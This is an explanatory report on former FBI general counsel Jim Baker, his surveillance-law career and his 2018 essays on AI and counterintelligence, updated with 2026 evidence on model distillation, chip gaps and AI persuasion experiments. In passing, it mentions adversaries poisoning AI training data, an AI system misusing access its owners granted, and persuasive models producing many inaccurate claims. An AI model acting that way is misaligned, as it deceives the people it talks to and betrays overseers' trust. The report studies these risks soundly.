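# Jim Baker, former FBI general counsel, on AI and national security law

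## Who Jim Baker is and the law he worked with

James A. (Jim) Baker is an American national security lawyer. He ran the Justice Department office that asked a secret court for permission to spy on suspected foreign agents inside the United States, and he was later general counsel of the FBI and deputy general counsel of Twitter. In 2018 he wrote four essays on artificial intelligence for Lawfare, a website on national security law. Lawfare's *Jim Baker* page says he is still a contributing editor there. He argued that AI, together with the hardware, data, money and people behind it, is a national asset that foreign spies will try to steal or corrupt. He also warned of what hostile governments could do by using AI to analyze data about Americans, and he wanted American agencies to insist on AI whose results somebody can explain.

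Jim Baker is easy to confuse with four other people who share his name. Judge James E. Baker wrote *The Centaur's Dilemma*, which is listed in Syracuse University's *James E. Baker Publications* (2025). Another James Baker led the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment and joined the AI company Anthropic in 2026, according to Defense One's *Former head of ‘Pentagon’s think tank’ joins Anthropic*. The other two are James N. Baker of Harvard and former Secretary of State James A. Baker III.

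### A career in surveillance law

Baker clerked for a federal judge in Detroit and became a prosecutor in the Justice Department's Criminal Division in 1990, Deadline Detroit reported when the FBI later hired him. The first case he tried alone was for gun possession. In 1996 he moved to the Office of Intelligence Policy and Review, the small unit that handled every application under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), the 1978 law governing electronic surveillance and searches for foreign intelligence inside the United States.

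He stayed for more than ten years and led the office from 2001 to 2007. In R Street Institute's *Transcript* of a podcast interview with Chuck Rosenberg, another former federal prosecutor, Baker recalls how the office changed. When he arrived, about seven lawyers handled some 800 to 900 FISA applications a year. After the 1998 bombings of two American embassies in East Africa, the fear of an al-Qaeda attack at the turn of the millennium, and September 11, the annual count was around 2,000 by the time he left. The staff had grown from about 20 people to about 125, and the budget from roughly $1 million to $30 million. Baker's team also built a secure computer system that automated much of the drafting, which he credited with making applications faster and more accurate.

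In January 2007 he took leave to teach at Harvard Law School. The Department of Justice's *National Security Division Announces Key Personnel Change in Intelligence Position* (2007) mentions two awards he had just received, the CIA's highest for counterterrorism and the department's own highest honour. He then held a national security post at the telephone company Verizon, returned to the Justice Department from 2009 to 2011, and took a legal job at the investment firm Bridgewater Associates, where James Comey was general counsel (Bellinger, *Jim Baker Appointed as FBI General Counsel*, 2014). Comey became director of the FBI and in January 2014 made Baker the bureau's general counsel. In that job Baker worked on the 2016 dispute with Apple over a terrorist's locked iPhone.

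Comey's successor, Christopher Wray, reassigned Baker in December 2017. Baker stayed on as an adviser and resigned in May 2018.

Baker was the FBI's top lawyer when the bureau opened its 2016 investigation into Russian interference in the presidential election and possible links to Donald Trump's campaign. Trump and his allies have called the investigation a plot against him, but Baker publicly defended it in 2019. The dispute was still going on in September 2026. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the Justice Department was then demanding testimony before a Florida grand jury about an alleged conspiracy against Trump within the intelligence agencies.

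Baker wrote the AI essays in his next job, as a visiting fellow at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, where he worked on AI, cyber security and national security. He held a parallel post at the Lawfare Institute. In January 2019 he moved to the R Street Institute, another think tank, as director of national security and cybersecurity. Some accounts put that move a year earlier, probably because the R Street Institute (2018) dated its hiring announcement 9 January 2018. The year must be a misprint, because according to the same announcement Baker advised the FBI until May 2018 and joined R Street from Brookings and Lawfare. The National Task Force on Election Crises' *James Baker* biography supports the later date, listing him at R Street from 2019 to 2020. He then worked at Twitter from June 2020 to December 2022, according to a hearing memo from the House Committee on Oversight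 and Accountability (2023).

### The dismissal from Twitter

Elon Musk, who had bought Twitter a few weeks earlier, fired Baker on 6 December 2022. In a tweet quoted by Business Insider, Musk cited Baker's "possible role in suppression of information important to the public dialogue". The firing came after the journalist Matt Taibbi had begun to publish the Twitter Files, a set of internal company documents. They concerned Twitter's decision in October 2020 to block links to a New York Post story about a laptop belonging to Hunter Biden, son of the presidential candidate Joe Biden.

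Baker's critics made two separate complaints. The first was about 2020, when, according to Legal Dive, Baker was among those urging Twitter to keep the story off the platform. Legal Dive quoted an email in which he wrote that the company needed "more facts to assess whether the materials were hacked". The second was about December 2022, when Taibbi accused Baker of vetting the first batch of files, without the new management's knowledge, before Taibbi received them. Musk said he had asked Baker about this and found the explanation "unconvincing".

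Above the Law (2022), a website about the legal profession, replied that Baker "was literally just doing his job", since a company's lawyers are there to protect it from legal risk. Baker testified under oath before a House committee on 8 February 2023. In his written testimony, *Statement of James A. Baker* (2023), he denied any conspiracy or improper suppression of documents, and said he knew of no unlawful collusion with the government over the laptop story. He noted that he had urged caution in 2020, and said that other lawyers or unidentified third parties had gone through at least some of the files after he left. He also confirmed that the Justice Department had once investigated his handling of certain information at the FBI, and said it had closed the matter without acting against him.

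The 2020 email supports both descriptions of it, because asking for more facts was cautious, and users could not share the story while Twitter waited for those facts. In his statement, Baker did not address whether he told Musk's team what he was doing in the vetting. He said his duties to a former client and his non-disclosure agreements limited his answers, so his public account may be incomplete.

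*Protecting Speech from Government Interference and Social Media Bias, Part I* (2023) records a hearing of the House Committee on Oversight and Accountability, whose members split on party lines. The Republican chairman, James Comer, accused Twitter of suppressing speech on the government's behalf. Jamie Raskin, the senior Democrat, answered that a private company may publish what it likes. Baker agreed with Raskin about the First Amendment but also offered the Republicans a suggestion. If Congress wanted to legislate, it should start with government officials by limiting their contacts with companies, requiring reports on those contacts, and making senior appointees approve the sensitive ones.

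### What counterintelligence means

In *Artificial Intelligence*, the first of the four essays, Baker (2018) took the definition of his main subject from Executive Order 12333. Ronald Reagan signed the order in 1981, and it is still the main presidential order setting the duties and limits of US intelligence agencies. The current text of *Executive Order 12333* (White House, 1981) includes amendments from 2003, 2004 and 2008.

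Section 3.5(a) defines counterintelligence as both the information an agency gathers and the actions it takes to "identify, deceive, exploit, disrupt, or protect against" certain threats. These are "espionage, other intelligence activities, sabotage, or assassinations" carried out for foreign powers, organisations or persons, for their agents, or for international terrorist organisations.

This definition covers much more than catching spies. Baker read "other intelligence activities" to include secret influence and disinformation campaigns. The verbs "deceive" and "exploit" also allow an agency to run operations against a foreign service as well as guard against one. Jurecic (2019), a Lawfare colleague, took Baker's summary from an essay about AI and used it to explain the FBI's counterintelligence investigation into the president.

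The FBI leads this work inside the United States, where foreign agents live among the people the bureau is supposed to protect. Finding them takes wiretaps, secret searches, informants and undercover work. Baker accepted that these methods affect the rights of Americans even when officials try hard to avoid it, and this legal difficulty occupied most of his career.

### How a FISA application reaches the court

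Congress addressed part of that difficulty with FISA, which requires the agency to get a judge's approval for a wiretap. Baker described to Rosenberg how applications were handled in his day.

The FBI could seek a FISA order only as part of an existing investigation of a suspected spy or terrorist, and it needed grounds for that investigation under the attorney general's guidelines. A FISA order is a tool within a case, much as a search warrant is in a bank robbery case. When a squad in a field office decided it needed a wiretap or a search, it wrote a request. The request went up through supervisors and lawyers in the field office and at headquarters, then across the street to Baker's office, where Justice Department lawyers turned it into an application. The two sides exchanged drafts and checked each allegation against the underlying documents. An agent, the department's lawyers, a senior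 national security official such as the FBI director, and the attorney general or a deputy all had to sign the application.

The process could take anywhere from a day to months. FBI agents called the office a "rusty gate", a criticism Baker thought unfair because somebody had to rank the requests by national priority. In an emergency, the attorney general could approve surveillance orally if the case met certain statutory conditions. The department seldom used that power before September 11 and used it often afterwards.

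The government has to show probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or an agent of one. Baker summarized probable cause as a fair probability, judged on all the circumstances, and warned against putting a percentage on it. The standard is deliberately far lower than the proof needed for a criminal conviction, because investigators are still trying to find out what is going on.

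The judges on the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court are ordinary federal trial judges who serve on it in addition to their regular work. The Chief Justice picks them for terms of up to seven years, and Congress raised their number from seven to eleven in 2001, according to *Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (FISC)*, a page by the privacy advocacy group EPIC. One of the eleven is on duty in Washington each week, according to the court's *July 29, 2013 letter to Ranking Member Grassley* (2013). The court had a narrower job under Section 702, the part of FISA that allowed the government to collect the communications of foreigners abroad with help from US companies and without individual warrants. For this collection, the court reviewed the government's general certifications and procedures but did not rule on each target.

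Only the government appears at these hearings, which lawyers call *ex parte*, because a suspected spy who learned of a wiretap would stop using the telephone. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court notes on its website that judges also hear requests for ordinary search warrants and criminal wiretaps in private and from one side. The comparison is fair until the judge signs. After that, a criminal defendant will often learn of the search and can challenge the warrant before trial. The target of a FISA order usually never finds out, so nobody outside the government can notice if the application left something out.

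The court depends on the candour of the government's lawyer because there is no opposing lawyer to expose the weak points in the case, as there would be in a normal lawsuit. Baker told Rosenberg that a lawyer in this position owes the court "the highest duty of candor" in the ethical rules and must disclose every material fact, including facts that hurt the application. He said that when his office found it had made a mistake, it told the court, the attorney general and Congress. In 2004 he personally warned the court's presiding judge about a failure in the handling of information from a National Security Agency programme.

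Critics have long pointed out that the court rejects very few applications. Baker agreed, and attributed this to his office's practice of sending the judges and their legal staff copies of applications while the signatures were still being collected. The court could then raise doubts early, and the lawyers could revise the application before a formal ruling. If that is right, the rejection rate is weak evidence that the judges are either strict or lenient. Outsiders must then rely on the word of the people involved, and Baker was describing his own office to a sympathetic interviewer. The department's inspector general and the congressional intelligence committees also provided oversight, and the committees' staff closely read the office's twice-yearly reports. The court can now hear independent legal and technical experts too. But all of these checks depend on an accurate file from the FBI,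 and in 2020 the inspector general reported inaccuracies in FISA applications. Baker discussed them in a podcast that the R Street Institute lists.

### His writing and talks on AI

Baker came to AI as a lawyer and was open about it. "I have never written a single line of code," Baker (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence*, admitted in the fourth essay, after technical readers had objected to his describing AI as a machine that thinks. His method with unfamiliar technology, he explained, had always been to ask dumb questions until he understood enough to make a decision. His known work on the subject is short enough to list:

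- Mid-2018: a Brookings panel on AI and security with John Allen, Susan Hennessey and Scott Tousley, which Lawfare released as a podcast. It is probably the "recent Brookings event" that Baker mentions in his first essay.
- 15 August 2018: the first Lawfare essay, which introduces AI and counterintelligence.
- 5 September 2018: the second, Baker's *Artificial Intelligence* (2018), Part II, on identifying and protecting valuable AI assets.
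- 25 September 2018: an interview on the Lawfare Podcast, Patja's *Jim Baker on AI and Counterintelligence* (2018).
- 10 October 2018: the third essay, Baker's *Counterintelligence Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), on foreign governments, AI and data about Americans.
- 24 October 2018: a lecture at Tufts, Tufts University's *Cybersecurity Policy Talk*.
- 29 October 2018: the fourth essay, on AI that people can explain and AI that they cannot.
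- 18 February 2019: a podcast interview, The Fletcher Forum's *On Counterintelligence and AI*.
- 2019: a Lawfare essay on encryption, which touches on how agencies should use AI.

Baker appears to have published nothing on AI since then. Lawfare's *Jim Baker on AI and Counterintelligence* (2023) is a replay of the September 2018 interview. All his known writing on AI therefore predates ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, a week before Musk fired him.

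## Protecting AI from foreign spies

In the first two Lawfare essays, Baker asked what a foreign intelligence service would want from American AI and how the government could protect it. He thought these questions had received remarkably little attention. He began by defining AI, because an agency has to know what AI includes before it can protect it.

### What there is to steal

Baker's shortest definition of AI was a machine that can think, by which he meant only that it takes in information, processes it in some meaningful way and improves over time. Its parts are hardware, such as fast processors; software, including the algorithms that let it learn; devices for taking in information and acting on it, from sensors to robotics; and data to store, analyze and learn from. He added a great deal of money and a small number of very talented people, and called all of this the AI ecosystem.

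The definition is loose by the standards of computer science, but it helps security officers identify what spies might target. A spy who cannot get at an algorithm may go after a chip design or the engineer who made it. In his second essay, Baker wrote that of these parts, he expected adversaries to want Big Data most, because, as he understood it, even fairly crude algorithms can excel if they have vast amounts of data.

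He also warned that an adversary might corrupt AI by tampering with its programming or training data. Baker mentioned this only briefly, but it fits his account of espionage, in which the ideal operation is one the victim never notices. A company with corrupted training data might notice only that its system sometimes makes strange mistakes.

### The heat map

Baker's first essay also made ten general points about counterintelligence, most of which have practical consequences for AI. Officers have to look for spying as well as react to it, for instance by recruiting sources inside foreign services. For AI, that means learning which companies and technologies a rival is after before it steals anything.

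Baker wrote that "too often, the adversaries will win." A free society has too many assets and too many adversaries to defend everything, and the adversaries are well funded, deceptive and patient. The FBI has faced intelligence threats from Moscow since 1917.

Officials therefore have to choose what to protect, and Baker proposed that they draw up a "heat map" of the AI ecosystem. The map would list the valuable assets, how vulnerable each one is, how well existing measures reduce the risks, and what gaps remain. Officials would also have to work out what an adversary thinks it needs to steal or corrupt, though Baker admitted they could never be certain whose assessment was better. The map would also be hard to make because much of the information belongs to private companies. Baker expected them to guard their data and intellectual property zealously, and thought they were right to.

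Counterintelligence happens mostly inside the United States, so protecting AI means watching the places where Americans build it. The people working around a valuable model are mostly engineers and academics who have done nothing wrong, and any wiretap or informant used against a spy among them will also pick up their conversations.

Besides supporting prosecutions, counterintelligence officers can turn a foreign service's recruit into a double agent, have a diplomat expelled, supply evidence for sanctions, publicly expose an operation, or warn the organization under attack. Warnings are probably the most useful for protecting AI, because a company can act on one immediately, while a trial takes years and may never reach a defendant who lives abroad.

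### The personnel records breach

Baker's main example was the theft of records from the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the federal government's human resources agency, which disclosed the breach in 2015. He was one of the victims. By his account, the breach compromised the identity of everyone in the government with a security clearance. The files also held detailed information about government employees' lives, families, friends and associates.

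Baker argued that the damage went beyond those people's privacy. An AI system could explore the files to learn how American officials think and act, and to look for patterns and weaknesses among intelligence officers and defense contractors. This might explain why anyone would want far more data at once than human analysts could read.

Baker wrote that he was not using the example to attribute the breach to anyone, and added in brackets, "I can't". He did not explain why, though a former FBI general counsel must keep quiet about any classified evidence he has seen. But he clearly hinted at China, which he had described as voracious in stealing American data in the sentence before he introduced the breach.

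In February 2020 Attorney General William Barr openly blamed China for stealing the OPM records. He did so in *Attorney General William P. Barr Announces Indictment of Four Members*, which announced charges against four Chinese soldiers over the theft of data on nearly 150 million Americans from the credit agency Equifax. Barr said such thefts "can feed China's development of artificial intelligence tools". That is close to Baker's argument, but the charges concerned Equifax, not the OPM theft, and Barr offered no evidence that anybody had trained an AI system on the OPM files.

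A thief could use an existing AI system to search such files for people worth recruiting, or train a new system on them in the hope of making it more capable. Baker conflated these two uses. The files are obviously suited to the search, but a system trained on them would learn a lot about American officials and probably very little about programming or mathematics.

### Does stolen data improve a rival's AI?

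The distinction matters because Baker based a much larger argument on the theft of data. He reasoned that if the United States and its allies keep losing data, their adversaries' AI will improve, and an adversary might be first to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at roughly human level across the range of cognitive tasks. He argued that AGI could give that country a permanent advantage over every competitor, and that in hostile hands it would be an existential threat to the United States.

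The best recent evidence that taking data can improve a rival's AI comes from distillation, in which a developer sends a stronger model many questions, keeps the useful answers and trains its own model on them. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation, describes a small case from 2024. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, had another OpenAI model translate them, and assembled 10,750 examples to train an Alibaba model. Baker had expected the volume of data to matter most, but these researchers wanted a few thousand good answers.

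Other campaigns were far larger. In September 2026 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused six Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, of distilling American models. Since 2024 the companies had extracted billions of tokens, the small chunks of text that models process, and the Chinese government was probably aware of it, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). By naming the companies, the agencies used public exposure, one of the tools on Baker's list. They also listed which models each company had targeted and how it disguised its requests, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

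*China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, published in October 2026 by the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, gathers figures released by Anthropic. Anthropic attributed to four Chinese companies at least 44.8 million exchanges with its Claude models, made through about 49,000 fraudulent accounts. It traced 28.8 million of those exchanges, made over about six weeks in the spring of 2026, to operators affiliated with Alibaba. The counts come from Anthropic, a rival of the four companies, and cover different periods.

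Chinese military researchers have trained defense systems on outputs from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, according to a Reuters review of more than 80 papers and patents (*Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems*, AsiaOne, 2026).

It is less clear that any of this is theft than it was with the OPM files. Distillation is a standard technique and not in itself illegal, and Chinese officials defended it on those grounds when American officials complained at a meeting in Chengdu in July 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic, however, restrict the use of their models' outputs to build competitors. American developers also build products on Chinese models, as *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) points out, but Chinese companies released those models openly. SCSP's test is whether the use is authorized. A company that hides behind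 thousands of false accounts is collecting by secret means, which is how Baker defined espionage.

### How much does distillation explain?

The three agencies called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the Chinese companies' strategy, CyberScoop reported. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. AsiaOne reported that two people familiar with the Chinese developers disagreed, calling it one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Just Security, a national security law site, took a middle position, arguing that China's efficiency gains "did not rest on engineering alone".

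The timing gives the doubters some support. SCSP tracks the gap between the best American and Chinese models on an index compiled by the research group Epoch AI from more than 50 benchmarks. The gap fell from roughly 26 points in September 2023 to about 3 in January 2025, when DeepSeek released its R1 model, and had widened again to about 9 by November 2025. Most of the narrowing came before the largest campaign Anthropic has counted, and much of it came before the period the agencies described. But earlier distillation may have gone unnoticed, and OpenAI has separately accused DeepSeek of getting around its restrictions to collect model outputs. SCSP also warns that benchmark scores cannot distinguish copied gains from independent ones.

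So Baker was right that a rival can improve its AI with data taken from Americans, though nobody has shown by how much. The data that mattered came from AI models, not from the records about people that he had in mind.

### Could a rival get to AGI first?

Distillation works better for catching up than for overtaking, because the student model needs a stronger teacher. A country that depended on it could expect to reach AGI only after someone else had. The Shanghai researchers themselves cautioned that relying too heavily on distillation could leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs. In April 2026, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, argued that the abilities of distilled models might not hold up as American companies get better at detecting distillation, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).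 Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, doubted that the government's plan to stop it would frighten the Chinese labs. If he is right, they can keep following closely for some time. Copying could also free money and effort for their original research.

They would still need computing power, and China is far behind on that. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, studied one of China's largest AI data centers for Epoch AI. They estimated its power capacity from the cooling equipment visible in satellite images, then worked out which Huawei chips it probably contains. They put its computing capacity at the equivalent of about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a plausible range of 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, and they expect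 the site to remain far behind until at least 2028.

Two sites may not be representative of two countries, but the wider figures are similar. Somala and Bye (2026) estimate in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that Huawei's total output of computing power is roughly a twenty-fifth of Nvidia's. Chinese companies can partly close the gap by smuggling chips or renting them in data centers abroad. Even so, Ahmed (2026) reported in late November, in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind their competitors.

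Baker included fast computers among the assets to protect but ranked data above them. Evidence from 2026 suggests that computing power limits China more than data does, and computing power is much harder to steal than a database.

It is also unclear how much China's leaders want AGI. Baker thought the dream of AGI would drive many countries to hoard data and steal one another's progress. But Chan (2026), a China specialist at Brookings, told a House committee in April that Chinese policymakers aim to put AI to use, not to reach AGI. At the same hearing, Mahmood (2026), in *China’s Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology*, described a "fast-following adversary" that hopes to overtake the United States by 2030. Both could be correct, since a country can aim to lead in factories and weapons without racing for AGI. But a government may also change its mind or hide its real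 aims.

### Would the advantage be permanent?

Baker gave little argument for the claim that AGI would confer a lasting advantage. He asked readers to imagine a country that built such a machine, mass-produced it and ended up with an "analytic army". That would be a large advantage, but it would last only if other countries could not build or steal the same thing.

The history of nuclear weapons suggests that they might. In *A New Counterintelligence Map for the AI Age*, his 2026 testimony to the House intelligence committee, David Feith recalled that America's nuclear monopoly lasted only until Soviet spies had penetrated the Manhattan Project. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, four years after the United States. Baker's two claims are in tension, because if AI secrets leak as easily as he feared, the first country to reach AGI will have trouble keeping it to itself.

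Without further argument, Baker's "permanent" is a guess, and he hedged it himself by writing "perhaps permanently" in the first essay. A defender could argue that AGI, unlike a bomb, could help its owner guard the secret, sabotage competitors or build something better before they caught up. Baker did not make this argument, though the shifting gap between American and Chinese models cannot rule it out, because those models came before AGI.

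Baker's case for better security does not depend on AGI being possible. He wrote that even if it proves impossible, countries will accumulate data in pursuing it, and that data will improve less capable systems that still matter.

### What the 2018 list left out

Much of Baker's list of assets has held up. At a House hearing in July 2026, Frank Cilluffo, a former homeland security official, said that China's main civilian spy agency would now be looking at the companies that build the most advanced models. Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026) reported that H.R. McMaster, a former national security adviser, complained that counterterrorism had drawn resources away from tracking Chinese spies. Baker had written in 2018 that counterintelligence came second to counterterrorism after September 11.

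The most important asset missing from Baker's list is a model's weights, the numbers it acquires in training, which store what it has learned. A thief who copies them gets the finished model without having to collect the data or pay for the training. Baker's categories of software and data could be stretched to include weights, but an official who followed his advice in 2018 would have treated the training data as the main asset to protect and might have overlooked the weights.

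He also did not foresee that a customer could copy much of a model's ability by asking it questions. Keeping intruders out does not prevent this, because the company sells the answers. It has to work out which customers are collecting them for a rival. Baker also did not consider that an AI system might itself misuse the access its owners have given it. *The Next Counterintelligence Problem Is Artificial* (Graves, 2026) treats this as a new kind of insider threat.

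Feith's testimony covers all but the last of these. Feith, a senior fellow at the Hudson Institute, a think tank, asked for a new counterintelligence "map", much as Baker had asked for a heat map. Feith's extends to the power grid, AI labs, the chip supply chain, young companies and military bases exposed to drones. Baker started from data, but Feith thinks computing power may be the United States' most important advantage. He wants to stop China from buying, renting, smuggling or stealing advanced chips, and from acquiring the equipment to make them.

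Feith also addressed a problem with Baker's map, which would have gone out of date. A startup that nobody in Washington has heard of can become strategically important within months, and Feith said the government has no systematic way of noticing. He proposed that officials identify such companies and offer them threat intelligence, a named contact and voluntary security checks. Only companies that take on sensitive contracts or receive classified information would face stricter duties. This is a more workable answer to corporate secrecy than Baker's because it gives companies a reason to cooperate.

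As of July 2026, the White House had told security agencies to help protect advanced AI models but still had not set up a dedicated counterintelligence framework for AI like the one it had ordered for quantum technology, according to Defense One.

### Insiders and foreign talent

Baker considered AI experts as valuable as the technology, and he discussed the subject with Lawfare's Benjamin Wittes in the September 2018 podcast. Patja, introducing the episode, wrote that people who work in AI "have become potential sources and assets". In his second essay, Baker wrote that a foreign intelligence service could hire experts through a front company without their knowing who employed them, recruit someone already inside an AI company, or plant its own person there.

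The case of Leon Ding, a former Google engineer, fits that warning. In January 2026 a jury convicted him of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets. Feith told the committee that Ding had taken more than 2,000 pages of confidential material on AI while quietly setting up a company in China.

Baker also wanted education and immigration policies that would train experts at home and attract them from abroad. He wrote that the newcomers would need protection too. He did not discuss how easily the search for insiders can undermine recruitment from abroad. If investigators treat foreign-born scientists as suspects, some will leave and others will decide not to come.

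In November 2018, two months after Baker's second essay, the Justice Department launched the China Initiative, a program against economic espionage and the theft of trade secrets. Prosecutors also charged university researchers, often with hiding Chinese affiliations or funding rather than passing on secrets. Several of these cases failed. A judge acquitted Anming Hu of the University of Tennessee in 2021, and in January 2022 prosecutors dropped their charges against Gang Chen of MIT. The following month Matthew Olsen, the head of the department's National Security Division, ended the initiative. He defended the motives behind the cases but accepted that the program had contributed to a perception that the department treated people with ties to China differently. Academics had also told the department that the prosecutions were creating a chilling atmosphere for research.

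It is hard to know how many scientists left because of the initiative, since people move for many reasons. By Baker's own standards, though, losing them would matter a great deal, because an expert who goes to work for a rival takes along years of knowledge that no spy has to steal. A heat map that showed only the risk of theft would leave out this loss.

The Ding case is a reason to keep looking for insider threats. Feith recommended that labs examine privileged access, conduct, unusual activity and undisclosed affiliations, while protecting civil liberties and openness. Most of these criteria concern what a person does rather than where they were born, but undisclosed affiliations were central to the failed cases against Hu and Chen.

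## What foreign governments could do with AI and data about Americans

In his third Lawfare essay, published in October 2018, Baker moved from what data foreign spies might take to how they might use it against the people it described. He summarized his argument as "AI + Big Data + High-Speed Computing = Power". He expected rich countries to pursue all three aggressively, because together they would let a government understand people, predict what they will do and then manipulate them.

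The formula is a slogan, since nobody can measure its terms in the same units. Multiplication would also suit Baker's argument better than addition, because a government can learn little about Americans from a stolen database it cannot process, and nothing from fast computers if it has no data.

### Understanding and predicting people

Baker expected that a rival with enough data would see habits Americans had not noticed in themselves, and would work out whom they knew and where they went. He quoted Justice Sonia Sotomayor's opinion in *United States v. Jones*, a 2012 Supreme Court case about a GPS tracker police had attached to a suspect's car. Sotomayor wrote that such monitoring produces "a precise, comprehensive record of a person's public movements". She said the record shows a person's family, political, professional, religious and sexual associations, and that the government can search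 it for years.

Baker thought the same was true of private activities that involve a connected device, such as browsing the web, using a phone app or wearing a biometric sensor. The Constitution restrains the American police Sotomayor was worried about, but not a foreign intelligence service that compiles the same record from abroad.

Baker's everyday example of prediction was targeted advertising. He asked whether adversaries could learn enough to predict how Americans would respond to particular stimuli, and answered, "Of course they would." He gave no figures for accuracy and did not distinguish between predicting individuals and predicting groups. An advertiser can make money by guessing slightly better than chance across millions of people, but an intelligence officer deciding whom to approach as a possible spy needs much better odds, because one wrong approach can expose the operation.

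Baker expected the amount of data to grow enormously as 5G networks connected more household and personal devices, most of them badly secured. Baker (2019) wrote in *5G Networks Must Be Secure and Reliable* that networks and devices should stop attackers from stealing data, using one connected device to attack another, or disrupting the network itself. He warned that the race to 5G could otherwise become "a cybersecurity and privacy apocalypse".

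### From prediction to manipulation

Baker wrote that if adversaries could predict behavior, it was "not too much of a leap" to think that they would try to manipulate it. It is hard to dispute that they would try, but he also claimed that they would get better at it as AI improved. He expected deepfakes, floods of useless information to hide what mattered, false reports that confirmed people's existing biases, and messages that set Americans against one another.

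His main example was the Internet Research Agency, a Russian company whose staff posed as Americans on social media. Special Counsel Robert Mueller had charged the company and Russian intelligence officers. Baker said he did not know whether the Russian operations had used AI, but guessed that they combined it with traditional intelligence work. The example shows that foreign governments try to manipulate Americans, but not that AI helps them do it. Baker also said that Facebook was already using AI to find suspicious accounts, and he expected both sides to keep improving.

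The reasoning also has a gap, because being able to predict what people will do doesn't mean knowing how to change it. A campaign can predict with near certainty how a loyal party member will vote and still have no idea what would change that vote. To manipulate people, an adversary has to know how a message will affect them, and researchers have now measured these effects in experiments.

### Does personal data make AI more persuasive?

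In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with one of 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared their ratings with those of a control group that no model had tried to persuade.

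Some of the models had information about the person they were talking to. In the simplest version, the researchers gave the model the participant's opening score and their written reasons for it. In others, they also used nine facts, such as age, gender and political party, to train the model or to select its replies. On average, personalization added 0.43 points to the effect, and no version added more than one point.

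Other changes had larger effects. A plain instruction to be persuasive moved opinions by 8.34 points, while an instruction to use plenty of facts and evidence moved them by 10.60. Many of the resulting factual claims were wrong. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination they could identify would move opinions by 15.9 points, and that nearly 30% of its factual claims would be inaccurate.

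This is evidence against Baker's mechanism, though the experiment's personal data consisted of only nine facts and a short explanation. Years of location records, or the personnel files that hackers took from the US government, are much more detailed and might help more.

A smaller study, *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), at first seemed to support Baker. It had 900 people hold short debates against either a human or GPT-4, and gave some opponents basic demographic data about the participant. When GPT-4 had the data, it was more persuasive than human opponents in 64.4% of the debates that did not end in a tie. The researchers also reported that GPT-4 was more persuasive with the data than without it.

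Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) withdrew the second finding in *Author Correction* after discovering a calculation error. Their best estimate still favors personalization by a wide margin, but the study was too small to settle the question, with a range of uncertainty that runs from a slight disadvantage to more than doubling the odds of agreement.

Using personal data to persuade people can also backfire. In the donation experiments in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026), appeals tailored to the recipient raised more money than generic ones in one study but not in the other. In both studies, appeals tailored to a different type of person than the recipient did worse than generic ones. An adversary with outdated data about Americans might therefore do better with generic appeals.

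Baker was more concerned with what people do than what they think. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models urge British adults to sign real petitions. In two experiments with 14,779 people, conversations of about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points. The effect was concentrated among people who already supported the cause.

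So personal data may be more useful for choosing whom to contact than for deciding what to tell them. A foreign government that could pick out sympathizers might be able to send them all the same message. It would still have to get their attention, which the researchers think may be the main obstacle, since they paid their own participants. Signing a petition also takes very little effort.

AI gives a propagandist an advantage over human persuaders. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* that AI moved opinions 4.6 points further than elite debaters did, even though the debaters had chosen the issues and researched them in advance. When the researchers limited the AI to human message lengths and writing speeds, it only tied with debaters who had practiced against it. The advantage seems to come from producing a lot of information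 very quickly. Baker was probably right that better AI makes manipulation more effective, but he put too much weight on knowing the target.

### AI in real influence operations

The closest known match to Baker's sequence is the work of GoLaxy, a Chinese company whose internal documents became public in 2025. According to *China's Surveillance Moves Overseas* (Benson and Goldstein, 2026), GoLaxy collects social media data, profiles the users it wants to influence, and then engages them through AI personas that adapt to them.

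Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) reported that GoLaxy had profiles of at least 117 members of Congress and more than 2,000 American political figures and thought leaders. GoLaxy denied the claims, and Axios could not verify the documents. The New York Times' *China Turns to A.I. in Information Warfare* (2025) reported that the company had run campaigns in Hong Kong and Taiwan but not in the United States. The profiles of Americans are therefore evidence only of preparation.

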